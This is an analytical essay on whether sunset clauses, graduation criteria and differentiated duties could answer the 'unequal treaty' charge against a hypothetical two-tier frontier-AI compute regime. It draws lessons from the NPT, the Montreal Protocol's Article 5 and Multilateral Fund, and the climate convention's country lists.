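# Graduation clauses, sunsets and differentiated responsibilities as remedies for unequal treaties

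## The charge of unequal treaties and three ways to answer it

A two-tier AI regime is an international arrangement in which a few states may train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), while all others accept limits on what they train in return for access or aid. The limit would most likely be a compute threshold, a cap on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Only upper-tier states could exceed it. No treaty of this kind is in force, though proposals exist and export controls already sort countries into groups.

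The obvious model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 (NPT). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons, submits to inspection and receives a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Governments were arguing about whether this was fair before anyone had signed the treaty. In March 1967 the Indian government told parliament that it should not be "a discriminatory or an unequal treaty" (Parliament of India, 1967). People in Asia still use the term "unequal treaties" for the agreements that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

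The word "apartheid" entered nuclear diplomacy through a fairly technical dispute. The United States wanted to bar other countries from developing nuclear explosives for civil engineering and to sell them the service instead. Kumar (2020) recounts in *NPT@50* that India's delegate M. A. Husain called this "atomic apartheid" at the Geneva disarmament talks of 1967 and 1968. Thirty years later, after India had tested five bombs, Singh (1998) applied the phrase to the whole non-proliferation regime in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Other critics have since extended it to "technological apartheid", the denial of useful modern technology to poorer countries. The apartheid charge is the complaint that a regime permanently divides states into those allowed a technology and those denied it.

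Writers on AI now say something similar, often in terms of landlords and tenants. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems that universities and companies abroad were already using. Ahmad (2026), writing in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, argues in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* that the episode repeated a lesson Pakistan had learned from decades of nuclear sanctions, that the United States leases out its expertise and keeps "the right of eviction". News Times' *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (2026), from Nigeria, concludes that security classification and alliance politics increasingly determine who can use the best models, regardless of what a customer can pay. ORF Middle East (2026) calls access to frontier models "a question of sovereignty".

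### Four complaints in one charge

The charge bundles several complaints together, and a treaty could satisfy one of them while leaving the others exactly as they were.

One charge is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty draws an arbitrary line. Singh, who was then advising India's prime minister, objected to a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". He argued that if the weapons make five countries safer, somebody has to explain why they would be dangerous in the hands of a sixth. The cut-off date supports his case. China first tested in October 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and Kumar notes that it had all the privileges of that status without signing the treaty or joining the talks. India first tested in 1974 and could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A defender of the treaty can answer that any date would have done, since the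 purpose was to keep the number of nuclear-weapon states at five.

In writing about AI, "arbitrary" tends to mean unpredictable rather than unjustified. Ahmad calls American chip controls arbitrary because they keep changing. Washington banned the export of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed it again within months. A fixed rule would stop the line from shifting without notice, but there might still be no good reason for where it was drawn.

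Another complaint concerns permanence. Singh objected that the NPT, which he describes as having had a fixed term of 25 years, became indefinite in 1995 and so legitimised the five arsenals "in perpetuity". With AI, inequality may become permanent even without a clause that makes it so. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* describes "techno-blocs", alliances that control access to the most advanced systems and set the conditions, and a narrowing window for developing countries. If a lead in AI helps its owner to build the next lead, a ten-year restriction could leave a gap that lasts far longer than ten years. But it is unclear how strongly leads compound. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are already good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the American price, which suggests that the gap just behind the frontier can close quickly.

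States below the line also complain that they had no say in drawing it. For the NPT this is perhaps half true, because India had a say but it changed very little. India and seven other non-aligned countries proposed five principles for the treaty, including an acceptable balance of obligations, and in November 1965 the UN General Assembly accepted these as the basis for negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote the draft, and by Kumar's account the principles did little to restrain them. The Assembly adopted the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 that abstained. Singh gives a starker example from 1996, when the negotiators of the treaty banning nuclear tests added a late clause that made its entry into force depend on 44 named states, including India, after India had explained why it could not join.

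The rest of the world "has little say" in how AI is built, tested and governed, according to Vashistha (2026) in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* adds that a foreign government can withdraw access on a whim, "without recourse". None of this requires a treaty. Leicht's *Cut Off* lists motives that developers and governments already have for restricting access: preventing misuse, model theft and distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). If they act on those motives, the fair comparison for a two-tier treaty is probably a two-tier world without one, where there is no text in which to set an end date.

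The remaining complaint is material loss. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). How much they stand to lose depends on what a regime withholds. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* observes that few countries can build a full AI ecosystem alone, and recommends that neighbours pool computing power and data. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that the opportunity within their reach is adopting the technology. On that view, Mongolia would lose almost nothing from a ban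 on training frontier systems, since it was not about to train one, but it would lose a good deal if it could no longer use other people's systems.

The problem with that reasoning is that India had no bomb in 1968 either, and its officials wanted to keep the option of building one. Kumar's archival documents give reason not to take the apartheid charge entirely at face value. In a note from April 1968, Husain treated the refusal to sign as already decided and advised the delegation to propose no amendments, because proposing them might imply a commitment to sign. He privately considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable", although the "atomic apartheid" speeches had relied on it. He also doubted that disarmament belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but wanted the delegation to keep raising it to justify staying out. A committee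 of senior officials added that India could vote for stronger disarmament provisions while saying that they did not go far enough. India's 1998 tests drew similar suspicion within South Asia. Himal's *India doomsday clock* attributed the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid to "the bomb's apologists" and argued that the nuclear threat to India had decreased.

A complaint can be useful to the person making it and still be true. A Swedish delegate to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a later Geneva forum, called the NPT "discriminatory by nature" but said its purpose deserved the support of the whole world. Many states without nuclear weapons have wanted the treaty's limit on who may have them to hold. Thomas Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely. Graham and Shaw (1998) list the view that more nuclear-weapon states would be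 bad for international security as one of the causes of the extension. Better terms can keep a country like Sweden inside an unequal treaty, but they probably would not have persuaded India to join in 1968.

### Three remedies

Drafters can answer the charge that a treaty is unequal by setting an end date for its tiers (a sunset), specifying the conditions that would end them (a graduation clause), or placing lighter obligations on states in the lowest tier (differentiated responsibilities).

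An end date is usually set by a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a given date unless the parties renew it. This is the natural reply to the complaint about permanence, but while the rule is in force, the line is as arbitrary as before and the losses continue. Whether a sunset clause also gives lower-tier states a say depends on the default rule, which determines what happens to a temporary arrangement if the parties cannot agree. If the arrangement expires by default, the incumbents (the states, and the firms within them, that already hold the technology or privilege) must win the others' consent to renew it. If it continues by default, an incumbent can preserve it by declining to agree, and the likely result is entrenchment, the lasting survival of an arrangement adopted as temporary.

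An exit criterion is the standard a state must meet, or the condition that must hold, for a tier or restriction to end. Graduation is a state's move from one tier to another because it has met such a standard. A sensible criterion could answer the complaints about both arbitrariness and permanence, because a state's tier would depend on something relevant that it does, such as securing its data centres or opening them to inspectors. Under the NPT's cut-off, by contrast, a state's tier depends on whether it had exploded a bomb before 1967, which nothing it does today can change. But other states still have no say if the incumbents both write the criterion and judge who has met it, and a standard that only rich countries can afford to meet permanently excludes the rest.

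Differentiated duties are lighter, later or better-funded obligations for some of the states in a treaty. Under the environmental law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), all states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. In the World Trade Organization, special and differential treatment means lighter or later obligations, and other favourable terms, for developing countries. The most generous terms generally go to the least developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations lists on the basis of low income, weak human assets and high vulnerability. A transition period, or grace period, gives some states extra time before a common rule applies to them, so it combines a lighter duty with an end date.

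Devices of this kind answer the complaint about material loss, especially when they come with money, but they are a poor answer to a dispute about rank. In 1967 the Indian delegate V. C. Trivedi told the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the body that negotiated the NPT, that non-proliferation had nothing to do with a quid pro quo: "Nobody wants any compensation." No remedy here is enough by itself to answer the complaint about having no say. Lower-tier states get a voice by taking part when the parties write the criterion, judge whether it has been met or vote on renewal.

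### Two distinctions

Lighter duties for weak states and wider permissions for strong states both create tiers, but they differ in who wants the tier to end. When a poor country has ten extra years to phase out a chemical, richer countries want the extension to end, and they have the money and bargaining power to make sure it does. When a few states may train AI systems that the rest may not, the powerful states gain from delay. Most precedents are of the lighter-duty kind, so even if every one of those tiers had ended, that would be fairly weak evidence that an AI tier would end.

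Graduation also works differently when it brings wider permissions instead of heavier duties. Governments have reason to put off heavier duties, but they would hurry to gain wider permissions. If the exit criterion were technical capability, the treaty would then reward the race that its drafters presumably wanted to slow. A criterion based on security or inspection has less of this problem.

The other distinction is between ending a restriction and ending the difference in how it treats states. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a treaty lets three states train systems above 10^26 FLOP and holds all others below that figure until 2040. If the restriction ends in 2040, any state may train what it likes. If the difference ends, the three states must also stay below 10^26 FLOP. Both outcomes treat states equally, but only the second keeps the limit, which matters to anyone worried about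 dangerous systems.

Singh had both in view when he offered a choice between "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament" and "equal security" for all. India had asked for decades that every state accept the same limit, but in 1998 it settled for having no limit itself. Complaints about the NPT also combine the two. If the treaty had expired in 1995, the ban on new nuclear-weapon states would have lapsed, but the five existing ones would have kept their arsenals. India's older objection, that the treaty set no deadline for eliminating those arsenals, was about the difference between the five and everyone else.

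Both endings are hard to promise. A general lapse is simple to write into a treaty, but if the danger remains when the date comes, supporters will want to extend the restriction, and the states under it can foresee this from the start. Ending the difference keeps the protection in place but requires the strongest parties to give up something they already have, and it is unclear who would make them do so.

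### Five questions for every case

The precedents range from refrigerants to patents to battleships, so comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. Does it end by itself? If an arrangement lapses unless the parties renew it, the work of building a majority falls on those who want to keep it. If it lasts until they agree to stop, the work falls on those who want to be rid of it.
2. Can a state reach the exit criterion by its own efforts? A government can tighten security at its data centres. It cannot alter the date of its first bomb test, and it cannot by itself bring about a condition that depends on the conduct of its rivals.
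3. Who judges? The state may classify itself, or the decision may lie with an expert body, a vote of all the parties or the incumbents alone.
4. Does anyone pay meanwhile? Payment can be money, technology or access. A binding duty to pay is worth more than a promise to try.
5. Did it end in fact? The treaty text cannot settle this one, because parties extend deadlines, carve out exceptions and sometimes let a date go by without doing anything about it.

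## The Montreal Protocol: a ten-year delay with a fund attached

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the usual example of differentiated duties that worked. Twenty-four countries signed it in September 1987. It limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful solar radiation. The most important at the time were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Industrial countries consumed most of the CFCs. Many poorer countries were only beginning to buy refrigerators, so limiting every state to its 1986 level would have allowed some of them almost no CFCs.

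Article 5 of the Protocol gives developing countries a transition period before they must phase out the same CFCs as everyone else. These countries form the treaty's lower tier, which in this case has the lighter duties.

### How Article 5 works

To qualify for the delay under the text now in force, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a state had to be a developing country, a term the Protocol does not define. It also had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the chemicals on the treaty's first list, which are the main CFCs and the halons found in fire extinguishers. It could meet this limit on joining or at any time up to 1 January 1999. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

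A state that qualified could delay its CFC limits by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". Its consumption could grow in the meantime, but not above the same 0.3 kilograms per person. For a country of 50 million people, the ceiling is

50,000,000 people × 0.3 kg = 15,000,000 kg = 15,000 tonnes a year.

For a country of a billion people it would be 300,000 tonnes, which helps explain why the industrial countries wanted China and India in the treaty.

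Percentage cuts were measured from a baseline, which for industrial countries was their 1986 level. For an Article 5 state, it was the state's average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. If the country of 50 million averaged 6,000 tonnes in those three years (an invented figure), its baseline would be 6,000 tonnes, even though its ceiling was 15,000. The late baseline years were generous but a little perverse, since a country that bought more CFCs in 1995 could go on buying more for the next decade.

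The dates below for industrial countries come from the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The last column applies the Article 5 timetable to the invented country.

| Limit on CFC consumption | Industrial countries | Article 5 states | Invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at baseline | 1989 | 1999 | 6,000 tonnes |
| 50% cut | none at this level | 2005 | 3,000 tonnes |
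| 75% cut | 1994 | none at this level | – |
| 85% cut | none at this level | 2007 | 900 tonnes |
| Zero | 1996 | 2010 | 0 |

The ten-year delay eventually became fourteen years. In London in 1990, the parties set a phase-out date of 2000 for industrial countries, which meant 2010 for Article 5 states. The industrial countries then brought their own date forward to 1996, while the date for Article 5 states stayed at 2010. A clause required the parties to review by 1995 how Article 5 states were coping and whether money and technology were reaching them. The parties kept the 2010 date after this review, although such reviews are an obvious opportunity to extend a delay.

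The default rule helped. The delay ended on its date unless the parties voted to change it, and a vote on the timetable needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of Article 5 states and a majority of the rest. Neither group could therefore move the date alone. (The 1987 text had asked for two-thirds of the parties representing at least half of all consumption, which in practice gave the big consumers a veto.)

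The supply of CFCs from industrial countries also had an end date. After 1996, their producers could still make a limited quantity for Article 5 states, but that allowance fell to 80% of its starting level in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. A developing country that wanted to ignore its deadline would have needed to make its own CFCs or get them from someone else who was breaking the rules.

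### The London bargain

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries more time to comply but hardly any money. In the original text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties undertook only to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, without naming a sum or setting up a body to pay it out. Many developing countries had also taken no part in the debate before the treaty. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999) reports that India and China registered strong reservations, while Malaysia called the treaty "inequitable" and "a trade war by environmental decree".

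Malaysia was referring to Article 4, which bans or heavily restricts trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them or are made with them. A country outside the treaty could lose both its supply of CFCs and the market for its refrigerators, and it stood to lose more with every country that joined.

By 1990 new measurements had shown that the original plan, to halve CFC use by 1998, was far too weak. A complete phase-out made sense only if the large developing countries took part. At the London meeting, the parties secured their cooperation by creating the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of assessment, on top of other aid. The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory must spend, say, $2 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, the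 Fund can pay for that, but not for the rest of the factory.

Article 5 states hold seven of the fourteen seats on the Fund's Executive Committee. Duval cites Frank Biermann's observation that aid recipients could, for the first time in such a body, block its decisions. This partly answers the complaint about having no say.

The parties also wrote the bargain into Article 5. Under paragraph 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on finance and technology. If the help does not come, a state that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that state.

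China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India had told the nuclear negotiators in 1967 that nobody wanted any compensation, but it did want compensation for giving up CFCs, and it joined once there was a fund to pay it. The most likely reason for the difference is that no government cared about CFCs for their own sake. A refrigerator that runs on something else is just as good, and using CFCs gave a country no status.

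The money came slowly. By October 1994, according to Duval, the Fund had received $216 million of the $393 million that governments had pledged, and had disbursed only $25 million. India threatened to leave the treaty. Part of the delay was administrative, but the United States also argued that contributions were not a legal obligation, a position that Duval thinks weak. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that developing countries, in turn, had to supply baseline data to keep their funding. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania, they got almost immediate results.

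### The 2010 deadline and what the Fund paid

Article 5 states had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999 and reach zero in 2010. They stopped on time, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The Multilateral Fund Secretariat, which is hardly neutral, credits full participation and compliance by developing countries, but the overall figures are consistent with its account. SEforALL's *Chilling Prospects 2022* (2022) put the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 98.6%, and the Ozone Secretariat put it at 99.5% in November 2026.

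According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund has spent $4.5 billion in grants on 10,584 projects in 144 countries. That is quite cheap for a 35-year programme. The Fund's *2025* (2025) records that the Executive Committee approved 286 projects worth $138 million in 2025.

Donors top up the Fund every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, which SAICM Knowledge describes as the largest replenishment until then. However, the IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) notes that, after inflation, the funding needed for that period was comparable to the $455 million the parties approved in 1994.

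The latest round was less generous. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The parties settled on $695 million, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is left over from earlier rounds. The Secretariat calls this adequate, though it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. The large unspent balance suggests that the Fund could not spend money as fast as donors provided it, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller sum will slow countries down. Still, a state that signed up to limits running into the 2040s has no assurance of funding beyond 2029.

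### New chemicals, new delays

Article 5 states kept their separate status after the CFC delay ended. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. The parties controlled those as well, with a new delay for Article 5 states: a freeze in 2013, cuts of 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance up to 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. Industrial countries had a phase-out date of 2020. Article 5 states also had longer to phase out methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, and reached their final limit in 2015, ten years after the others.

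The parties next turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, and in October the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce it. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, which have hot climates and mostly fast-growing demand for air conditioning, wanted more time than other developing countries. The amendment splits Article 5 states into two groups.

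| HFC limit | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10% cut | 2029 | 2032 |
| 20% cut | none at this level | 2037 |
| 30% cut | 2035 | 2042 |
| 50% cut | 2040 | none at this level |
| Final cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Both groups of developing countries may add 65% of their HCFC baseline to their HFC average, so most of these countries start with an allowance larger than what they were using. Industrial countries began their cuts in 2019 and are due to reach an 85% reduction in 2036. They are also split into two groups, so the protocol now has four tiers, up from two in 1987.

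Kigali also changed the end point from zero to a limit above zero, which may matter more than the extra tiers. When the final limit is zero, all differences between states' limits disappear at the last deadline, even if their baselines differ, because 0% of any baseline is zero. Under Kigali, a Group 1 state may go on using 20% of its baseline indefinitely from 2047, while an industrial country may use 15% of a different baseline. The gap is small and the parties can adjust it, but the current text sets no date on which all states have the same limit. Any AI treaty built on a cap above zero would face the same drafting problem.

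The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 175 ratifications among the Protocol's 198 parties and says that almost all parties have met their initial HFC targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. EIA (2025), a briefing from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, found that 14 of 122 developing countries with usable data had consumed more HFCs than their baseline. One of them, Saint Lucia, had a deferral because the pandemic had distorted its baseline years.

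Few states have graduated, even as the Protocol has added new chemicals. In the early years, some countries changed tiers because of their consumption data, and Victor credits the Protocol's Implementation Committee, a standing body of ten states that deals with compliance, with a central role in deciding how to classify and reclassify them. But the test measured only CFCs and halons, and the period for meeting it ended in 1999. Since the 2010 phase-out, almost every state has consumed close to none of either, so consumption of these chemicals no longer distinguishes the tiers. The Protocol sets no income or emissions threshold in its place.

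The only remaining way to leave the Article 5 list is to ask. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia did so, and all five were joining the European Union or had just joined. EU members may meet their consumption limits jointly, so a member with a slower timetable would have been awkward. A country that simply grows rich has little reason to give up later deadlines and access to grants. Several former Soviet republics, including Georgia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, have moved in the other direction and obtained Article 5 status.

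The result is a list that no longer follows wealth very closely. Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are Article 5 states. So is Kuwait, which in 2026 holds one of the developing countries' seats on the Fund's Executive Committee. Tajikistan, which is far poorer than any of these, is in the upper tier. Victor describes how the formerly communist countries that did not count as "developing" could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and had to seek help from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, instead. (The climate treaties also began with fixed lists of countries and ran into similar trouble.)

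### Breaches, reported and unreported

Most breaches on record are small, and many turn out to be clerical. In November 2025 the parties found Zambia in breach of its HFC limit, but it had counted refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as ingredients, and its corrected data put it in compliance. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) lists several more cases that corrected figures resolved. Other countries did exceed their limits. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against a limit of 25,280, and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties rejected that as too slow, and its new target is 2027. Tajikistan exceeded its limit by about 8% in 2023 and had still not produced a plan by July 2026. Israel, an upper-tier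 state, consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.6, blamed the war, and was well under the limit again a year later.

Baselines can also change. The Ozone Secretariat's record for 2025 shows that the committee backed revised figures for Brazil, Morocco, Guinea and several small island states, and asked Somalia and Armenia for better evidence. Revised baselines also cleared Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina of suspected breaches. Correcting bad data is legitimate, but a higher baseline has the same effect as a looser limit and attracts much less attention than an extended deadline.

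North Korea's was the only case that led to a sanction. It had promised to stop making HCFCs by 2023 and to cut its consumption to 33.2 tonnes, but it reported production of 24.77 tonnes and consumption of 57.76. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, adopted in November 2025, the parties suspended all HCFC trade with the country, the first time they had suspended a member's rights under the treaty. North Korea replied that United Nations sanctions had cut it off from the aid it was due as an Article 5 state. Paragraph 5 describes roughly that situation, but the parties went ahead anyway. In their defence, North Korea had ignored repeated requests to explain itself. The suspension probably had little practical effect, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

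All these cases depend on what governments report about themselves, and the most serious breach did not appear in any report. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to expand insulating foam, should have ended everywhere in 2010. In 2018 a team led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration published measurements showing that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before, because someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year. In 2019 a second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then the Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

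The Chinese government inspected foam factories and shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. The parties asked for more research and better monitoring but did not find China in non-compliance. It seems fair to treat the episode as law-breaking by firms rather than as a secret extension of the delay. But it went unnoticed for years, and the treaty's own reporting system would not have caught it.

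Monitoring is still patchy. The Fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to measure controlled gases in the air, but in November 2026 the parties could not agree on the operating terms for countries that host new stations. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22, far exceed reported ones. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites studies that link 20 to 50% of the difference to eastern and northern China. In their Kigali decision on HFC-23, the parties encouraged states to share data voluntarily.

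### Whether cheap substitutes explain the success

A sceptic could say that Article 5 and its Fund mattered little, because chemical companies found affordable replacements for CFCs and countries would have switched anyway. If so, the Protocol offers little guidance for a technology that has no ready substitute.

The Montreal Protocol has made its deepest cuts where alternatives exist, with exceptions for uses that have none. It still permits countries to fumigate traded goods with methyl bromide, and they have used about 8,000 tonnes a year for this purpose for three years. Chemical plants may also make controlled substances as raw material for other products. According to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee, this exempt production has grown since 2015 and reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024.

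But the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when international limits were expected. Without the threat of a ban, the company would have had little reason to develop something more expensive.

The substitutes were also more expensive, at least for a factory that had to re-equip. In 1996, the year industrial countries stopped using CFCs, China's planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used them. The government put the cost of converting refrigerator production at $260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more help. That figure may be too high, since a government asking for money has reason to overstate its costs. Foam makers in Shandong had no such reason to exaggerate, and they secretly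 and illegally went back to CFC-11 to save money when substitutes had been on sale for two decades.

North Korea is a poor test of what happens to an Article 5 state without the Fund. Its HCFC output did stay high, but the country is also cut off from much else, including most normal trade in equipment.

Substitutes were probably necessary, and the treaty's design mostly affected how soon poorer countries adopted them and who paid. Those countries might well have switched eventually anyway, as manufacturers elsewhere stopped making equipment for CFCs, but it is hard to say how many years later. The design also relied on the fact that the incremental cost of giving up CFCs could be calculated factory by factory and came to a few billion dollars in total. Where a state gives up a capability that has no close substitute, it is much less clear what a fund would pay for.

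## The climate treaties: from fixed country lists to self-chosen pledges

The Montreal Protocol let poorer countries comply later, by set dates. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 (UNFCCC, or the climate convention) also gave poorer countries lighter duties, but it set no date for the difference to end and no standard for moving a country from one group to another. It listed the countries with heavier duties by name. The lists have hardly changed since, and in 2015 the parties stopped using them to decide who must cut emissions.

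### Contribution and capability

The principle behind the lists is common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which some people now want to apply to AI. Its best-known statement is Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at the Earth Summit in June 1992. Principle 7 bases states' different responsibilities on their different contributions to environmental damage. In it, developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own, because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

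The climate convention, which states began signing at the same summit, words the principle slightly differently. Article 3 adds "respective capabilities" and provides that developed countries should therefore take the lead, but it omits the acknowledgement in Principle 7. The United States also recorded its own interpretation of Principle 7 at Rio. It accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise, but rejected any interpretation that implied liability or reduced developing countries' responsibilities.

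A duty based on contribution is like a debt, because a rich country that becomes poor still owes it and a newcomer starts to owe as it emits. A duty based on capability is more like a progressive tax, because it depends on a country's current income. The two grounds give the same answer for Germany or Malawi. They give different answers for Singapore, which is rich but has added very little to the world total, and for Ukraine, which emitted heavily in Soviet times and is not rich.

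Neither ground supports a permanent list, because incomes and shares of past emissions both change. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, cites a scientific estimate that about 58% of emissions from industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. The other 42% came between 1990 and 2019, mostly after the drafters had finished their lists.

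### Annex I and Annex II

Annex I lists the countries that belonged in 1992 to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, together with Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe. Each must adopt and report on policies to limit its emissions, with the aim of returning emissions to their 1990 level. Annex II lists only the OECD members, which must also help developing countries with money and technology. All other parties ("non-Annex I" countries) have general duties, such as reporting their emissions and drawing up climate programmes.

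Like the Montreal Protocol, the climate convention makes poorer countries' performance depend on whether the promised help arrives. But Annex II sets no amounts for this help, and the convention has no counterpart to the protocol's Multilateral Fund with its assessed contributions.

The convention still has no exit criterion, and the closest it came to an exit rule was a single review of its country lists. The clause, quoted in UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001), required the parties to examine the lists by the end of 1998 and consider changes "with the approval of the Party concerned". A country that had grown rich could therefore refuse to move, and the clause set no threshold for income or emissions. The parties were still arguing about Turkey when the deadline passed. In 1999 Indonesia called for guidelines on adding and removing countries, according to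 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Topic Index of the UNFCCC COP-5 High Level Segment* (1999).

A country outside Annex I can choose to take on the emissions duties of Annex I countries by sending a notification. Changing the lists requires a formal amendment, which in practice passes only if no country objects.

### Kyoto and the American objection

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the convention's aims were too weak and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I.

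In December 1997, the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 states and the European Union, averaging 5% below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. They settled the individual targets by bargaining. The EU accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8%. China, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had no targets.

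In July 1997, before the Kyoto talks ended, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not sign a protocol binding Annex I countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world.

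Under Kyoto, a country stayed on its list until the parties agreed to move it, but its emissions target lapsed at the end of 2012 unless they agreed on another. States with heavier duties therefore only had to wait for them to expire. Canada withdrew, Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period from 2013 to 2020, and the states that accepted them produced only around 15% of world emissions. The amendment containing the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. There has been no third period. The Court considers Kyoto still in force, but the treaty sets no emissions limits for any year after 2020.

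### Who changed lists

The drafters put Turkey on both lists, Annex I and Annex II, because it was in the OECD in 1992. That year it emitted 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, against an Annex I average of 14.37, according to the position paper in UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021). Turkey refused to join the convention on those terms. Pakistan and Azerbaijan proposed in 1997 to delete Turkey from both lists, but the parties failed to agree at three conferences. In 2000 Turkey offered to stay in Annex I if it could leave Annex II. The parties accepted in November 2001 and recognised Turkey's "special circumstances" in UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001). Turkey joined in 2004.

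Turkey's removal from Annex II freed it from the duty to pay, but it still could not receive money set aside for non-Annex I countries. It signed the Paris Agreement as a developing country. In 2021 it asked to leave Annex I as well, pointing out that it already counted as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but it is still in Annex I.

Kazakhstan, by contrast, asked to join Annex I in 1999 and gave notice in 2000 that it would accept the emissions duties. UNFCCC's *Amendment proposed by Kazakhstan to add its name to the list* (2001) records the parties' agreement that Kazakhstan would belong to Annex I under the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified the protocol, but not under the convention. It ratified in 2009, according to the Central Asia Climate Portal. In 2010, already the third year of the 2008 to 2012 commitment period, it proposed a target for that period equal to its 1992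 emissions (IISD, 2010). It did receive a target for the second period, but the amendment containing it entered into force on that period's last day.

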